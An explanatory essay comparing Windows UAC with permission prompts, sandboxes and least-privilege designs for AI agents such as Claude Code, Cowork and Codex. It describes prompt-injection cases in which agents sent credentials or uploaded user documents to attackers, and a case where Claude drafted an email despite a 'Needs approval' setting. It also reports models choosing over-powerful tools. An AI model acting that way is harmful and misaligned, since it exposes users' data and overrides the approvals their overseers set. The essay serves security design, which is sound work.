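That is about 5% of runs, compared with the 24% of unsafe requests that people approved with the best prompt. The two tests used different cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they raise the question of why a person should decide at all when the monitor can already provide the answer. The researchers suggest having people decide where the monitor's result is uncertain, and telling them what evidence is missing.

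Both uses depend on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of the log and had the monitor block anything it couldn't classify, the agent finished only 77% of its harmless runs. A company would therefore have to record every tool its agents use, including those made by other firms. A summary that is wrong but confidently worded could mislead people more than no summary would, and the study didn't test whether people notice such errors.

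### Confining the agent

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a program can reach. Anthropic announced one for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). By default, commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses, but they can read most files on the computer.

Anthropic considers it necessary to limit both network access and file changes. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's login keys to an attacker, and an agent that could change any file could give itself network access.

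In the sandbox's automatic mode, most commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt. According to *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, the user still gets a prompt when a command needs a new internet address or can't run in the sandbox. A few drastic commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, always trigger a prompt.

In Anthropic's internal testing in 2025, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A cut that large could make each remaining prompt more likely to be dangerous. If 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 6%. Removing all the prompts that Windows itself triggered in Vista would have raised the share from the same 1% to only 1.7%.

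However, the 84% figure measures only the number of prompts, not how carefully people answer the remaining prompts. Claude Code users have had the sandbox for more than a year, easily long enough for habituation to appear, but Anthropic gives no separate approval rate or catch rate for people who use it.

Another company, Cursor, reported in February 2026 that its coding agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox than outside it. This figure is lower, but stops aren't the same as permission prompts, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Cursor's sandbox works less well.

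A sandbox still works when the user has been deceived, which is a clear advantage over any prompt. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A prompt would have gone to the colleague who had just requested the work, whereas limits on files and network addresses would have stopped the credentials from leaving.

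### What a sandbox leaves open

The agent has to be able to change the project it is working on, so a sandbox can't protect the project from the agent. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a command that deletes project files can run without a prompt, even if the user has to approve ordinary edits. The code editor Zed reduces this risk by blocking its agent from writing to the folder that holds a project's history, so the user should be able to recover earlier versions.

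An agent can also do harm through an approved address, because the sandbox checks where a connection is going but not what it is for. An agent allowed to contact the team's code server to download changes may also be able to delete a colleague's branch there.

Outsiders reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork's sandbox let it connect to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to function. A file with planted instructions got the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the sandbox didn't block the upload because every connection was to an approved address. Anthropic has since restricted Cowork to the user's own session, and has learned to treat each approved address as permission for everything the agent can do there.

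Claude Code's sandbox also covers only commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files directly follow the ordinary permission rules, and an agent that operates other programs by controlling the screen works on the user's real desktop.

Some of the remaining prompts change the sandbox itself. A user can permanently approve an internet address, which the agent can then use in later work. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside, and a user who wants to finish the job has an obvious reason to agree. Companies can turn this option off, but where they don't, the protection still depends partly on how carefully people answer.

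### What confinement costs

Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so programmers who need it have to run it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed.

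People who can't judge a shell command aren't well equipped to approve exceptions, so Anthropic first built Cowork to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has shared. The agent had no way to request an exception. But Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, and Anthropic eventually moved part of the agent outside it. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

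Stricter limits can also prevent useful work. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested coding agents on tasks such as uploading a status report. With a restrictive sandbox, the agents completed 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They chose tasks in which security and usefulness conflict, so the loss would probably be smaller in everyday programming. But a programmer whose agent fails at even a few tasks a day may loosen the sandbox or turn it off.

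## Which parts of the Windows design fit AI agents

According to *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, any permission system has to determine what a program can access and when to ask the user. UAC decides both by whether a program needs administrator rights. This works if the most harmful actions require those rights, but an AI agent can take many of its most harmful actions without them.

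### A system service and an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a database, and the agent tries to install it as a system service, a program that Windows can run in the background even when nobody is logged in. Installing a service requires administrator rights, so an agent running with the filtered token can't proceed until the user approves a UAC prompt. A prompt makes sense here because a malicious service could affect everyone who uses the computer and keep running after the agent has closed.

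Suppose the same agent can use the person's work email, and a supplier writes to ask about an order. The agent replies and attaches the company's confidential price list. Sending that list could do more damage than a badly installed database, but no UAC prompt appears because sending email doesn't require administrator rights. UAC is working as intended, since it was never meant to keep a user's programs away from that user's own documents.

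People objected to this dividing line long before AI agents existed. In a web comic from April 2013 (explain xkcd, *1200*), someone who steals a laptop while its owner is logged in can read the owner's email, take their money and impersonate them to friends, but can't install drivers. When the comic appeared on Schneier on Security (2013), a reader replied that the protection wasn't worthless, because recovering from malicious software is much simpler if it hasn't got into the operating system. That is a good defense of the prompt for the system service, but it doesn't help with the email, since reinstalling Windows won't bring back a message.

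For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, opened Gmail without approval, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser.

A useful gate for email would have to examine the message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents must extend to details such as the recipient, the payment amount or the content sent. A general permission to send email covers both a thank-you note and the price list. A system could still withhold some rights, for example by letting the agent write drafts but not send them, or send them only to colleagues. The email example therefore counts against using administrator rights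 as the dividing line much more than against withholding rights.

### The two designs compared

| | UAC | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Standard rights for every program | Often all of the user's rights, unless a sandbox or separate account removes some |
| What triggers a request | A program needs administrator rights | A protected resource, a fixed rule, or a judgment about consequences |
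| What the user grants | Full rights for a whole process | An action, a plan, a set of folders or a session |
| How long it lasts | Until the process ends | Anything from one action to permanently |
| Who asks | A program, which Windows can often identify by its publisher's signature | An agent that composes its request as it works |
| Who controls the prompt | Windows, on the secure desktop | The operating system, the agent product, or the model itself |
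| How often | In about a third of login sessions by 2008 | Up to hundreds of times a day |

### Reduced rights by default

UAC's default of running programs without administrator rights is the part that carries over best to AI agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons. This protection also doesn't depend on the user reading a prompt.

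*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) bases a whole security design on the comparison between agents and operating systems. It treats the language model as an untrusted user and the software that runs the model as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which enforces the rules whatever the user does. The paper suggests that agents need something like sudo, a Unix command that temporarily gives a user higher rights for a particular task. An add-on that reports the weather, for example, shouldn't have access to private email.

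OpenAI has built a version of this for Codex using components of Windows. By default, Codex runs with the user's permissions, so without a sandbox it can do anything the user can. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent run everything.

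OpenAI's solution uses a restricted token, which is related to UAC's filtered token. When a program with this token tries to change a file, Windows checks that both the account and at least one identity on a second, shorter list have permission. OpenAI created an identity just for the sandbox and gave it permission to change the project folder. Any program the agent starts inherits the restriction, much as programs opened from the Windows desktop inherit the filtered token.

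Unlike UAC's filtered token, which lets a program change any of the user's own documents, Codex's token blocks most such changes outside the project. The agent can still read most of the user's files, so OpenAI also wanted to restrict its network access. Windows Firewall couldn't target only programs with a restricted token, so OpenAI created separate Windows accounts for the sandbox and used the firewall to block one of them from the network. Because creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, the user elevates a setup program once. The agent itself runs without elevation.

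Microsoft's code editor VS Code also keeps the limits separate from the prompts. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that even if a user chooses "Allow all", which skips every confirmation, an enabled sandbox still restricts the agent's terminal commands. This is much better than "Never notify" in Windows 7, which removed the prompts and the reduced rights together. But the sandbox doesn't cover some of the agent's built-in tools, which have their own permission checks, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

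### When agent products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) is the most detailed survey of approval designs. It covers 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products could stop and ask a person while the agent worked. Wang and colleagues compare the designs by what the user approves, how broad each approval is, what triggers the request, which answers the user can give, what the product does to reduce fatigue, and how much information the user sees.

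The triggers vary the most:

- every action, or nearly every action
- an attempt to go outside a sandbox, as in Codex
- a high estimate of the action's risk
- a command that matches a list of dangerous patterns
- a rule the user has written
- the agent's own lack of confidence

UAC is closest to the second of these designs, because ordinary work continues without interruption and a prompt appears only at a fixed boundary. Its other features are near the minimal end of the map: the user can only say yes or no, Windows doesn't save the answer, and the prompt identifies the program without describing its effects. Some agent products let people edit an action before approving it, or show exactly which lines of a file will change. However, Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays were for less common kinds of approval, such as plans and file changes, while the everyday prompt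 usually showed a raw command.

A research system called RTBAS prompts the user only about risky actions. In its published tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

### No developer to declare the rights

UAC depends on developers knowing what their programs will do. A program's manifest declares whether it needs administrator rights, and the declaration is the same every time the program runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no equivalent. The system has only a task in ordinary language, which can change at any moment.

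In one example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, to say that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. But by then it may have read instructions planted in text from strangers, so working out the new permissions from everything in its memory is risky. Clearing the memory first would be safer, but the agent would lose the work it had done.

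OpenAI had the same difficulty with AppContainer, the sandbox that comes with Windows. AppContainer suits programs whose exact needs can be listed in advance, while Codex may run almost any tool a programmer uses.

The right permissions also depend on the person. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. It would frustrate a customer of a small specialist travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

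A designer can avoid some of this by protecting resources, as Windows 11 does with six personal folders. But that doesn't help with an agent that needs the mail account to do its job. The alternative is to sort actions by their consequences, but *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) warns that sorting mistakes cause either too many prompts or critical actions that nobody reviews.

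Microsoft also made mistakes in deciding which operations should require administrator rights. Windows XP, for example, required them for changing the time zone. But the set of operations was limited, so Microsoft could go through it and fix the mistakes one at a time. Nobody can make a similar list of the emails that would be harmful to send.

The gate also needs to be where an action's meaning is visible. An agent that controls a browser works through clicks and keystrokes, and the click that sends a message looks much like the click that closes it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a sandbox, ceLLMate, that instead applies its rules to the browser's requests to websites, where posting a comment is easier to distinguish from reading a page.

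### What one approval leads to

Agents usually ask for narrower permission than a UAC prompt grants. In the email example, a user could approve a single message after reading it and checking the attachment. This improves on the Windows design, but even a narrow approval can lead to steps the user didn't foresee, as when someone approves a routine-looking setup script without knowing what code is in it.

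Several narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses this. Suppose an agent may read sales figures, save files to a shared folder, and start a weekly job that emails the folder's contents to customers. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let the agent send the sales figures to customers. The paper also considers an agent that can't read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. Combinations are less of a problem in UAC, but only because a single approval already gives a program nearly every permission.

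### Taking rights back

Windows takes administrator rights back when the elevated process ends. Agent products would benefit from copying this, because their permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 products offered any way to narrow an agent's permissions after widening them. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, the user could not withdraw it from that session. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old one restored it.

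*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a form of just-in-time elevation for agents. An agent starts with a small set of rights and requests more when a task needs them, within limits that its owner has set. Each additional right expires after a time and uses up a budget while the agent holds it, so an agent that keeps rights it doesn't need will run short of budget.

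The price depends partly on how powerful the right is. In one possible scale, reading costs 1, writing 3 and administering 9. It also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of rights, such as reading untrusted material, reading sensitive data, and being able to send something out or make changes. If *φ* is the share of the combination that the agent has already held in the session, then

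price multiplier = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

An agent that has held one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent that has held two pays 3 times. The system refuses any request that would complete the set.

A right still counts toward the combination after the agent gives it up. Windows can end an administrator's rights by destroying the token, but an agent that has read a confidential file still has the contents in its memory after it loses access. Copying UAC's expiry rule alone would not be enough.

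This rule would stop the agent from sending the price list even if nobody read a prompt. But it would also stop most useful email. An inbox usually contains both strangers' messages and private information, so an agent that had read one could hardly ever send a reply. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they say it's an open question how well it would work.

### Who is asking

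A UAC prompt can show a publisher's signature, which helps because the same signed file contains the same code every time. A signature is much less useful for judging an agent's request. It could confirm that the request came from Claude Code, but it would be valid whether Claude Code was doing what the user wanted or following instructions planted in a web page. The user needs to know the reason for the request, and often the only explanation available comes from the agent.

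Keeping the prompt and its settings out of the requester's reach is therefore even more important. Pirch and colleagues studied four agents that users run on their own machines and extend with add-ons. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. In UAC, a separate Windows service with higher rights than the requesting program does that job.

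*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing with a rule like the one Microsoft added after the dispute over the Windows 7 beta. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's project without a prompt, but it needs approval to change anything else in the user's home folder, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions.

Other products let a model give approval on the user's behalf. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's email tool to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking them. Claude's stated reason was that their request implied permission. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Windows 7's auto-elevation also skipped asking the user, but only under fixed conditions that Microsoft could list in advance.

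### Whether the person is still needed

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved, partly because another model can't reliably judge what the user wants. They point out that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument was already weakening when they made it, because Claude Code's auto mode had appeared in March 2026. VS Code now offers a similar model-based reviewer, though the user still decides on any action the model doesn't approve.

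Their argument about missing information is stronger. If the user never said whether the supplier may see the price list, even a better model can't find the answer in the request. At a UAC prompt, the person mainly confirms that they meant to start a program, whereas an agent's user may have to supply a preference that exists nowhere else. In principle, this makes human approval more valuable for agents, but it doesn't make people more likely to read the prompt. Wang and colleagues call the current arrangements "broken".

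In *The Agent Permission Prompt Has a Habituation Curve*, Pan compares agent prompts with UAC dialogs and expects them to fail in the same way, only faster, because agents ask far more often and because refusing usually means that users have to do the work themselves. The frequency of prompts is a serious problem for any design that copies UAC's prompt without making it rare. The second reason is only partly right, because an agent can often find an acceptable alternative after a refusal, whereas a canceled installer doesn't run.

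### Pressure on developers

The prompts also gave software companies a reason to write programs that needed fewer rights. eWeek's *Learning to Love UAC* said that if a program constantly caused prompts, "it's the programmer's fault". Something similar has happened with agents. Wiesen describes the constant approvals as inefficient and annoying, and OpenAI responded by building a sandbox in which many commands no longer need approval.

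The pressure to reduce rights may be weaker for agents, however. Outside developers couldn't turn off UAC's prompts for their own programs, but the company that makes an agent often makes its approval gate too, so it can remove prompts that annoy customers without reducing the agent's rights. Microsoft, which controlled both UAC and its own programs, exempted many of those programs from prompts in Windows 7.

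The model also chooses which tools to use, and it doesn't hear from annoyed customers while it works. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. Their budget is meant to discourage this by showing the agent how much of the budget each right uses. They concede that an agent has no built-in reason to save its budget, so developers would have to train or instruct it to do so.
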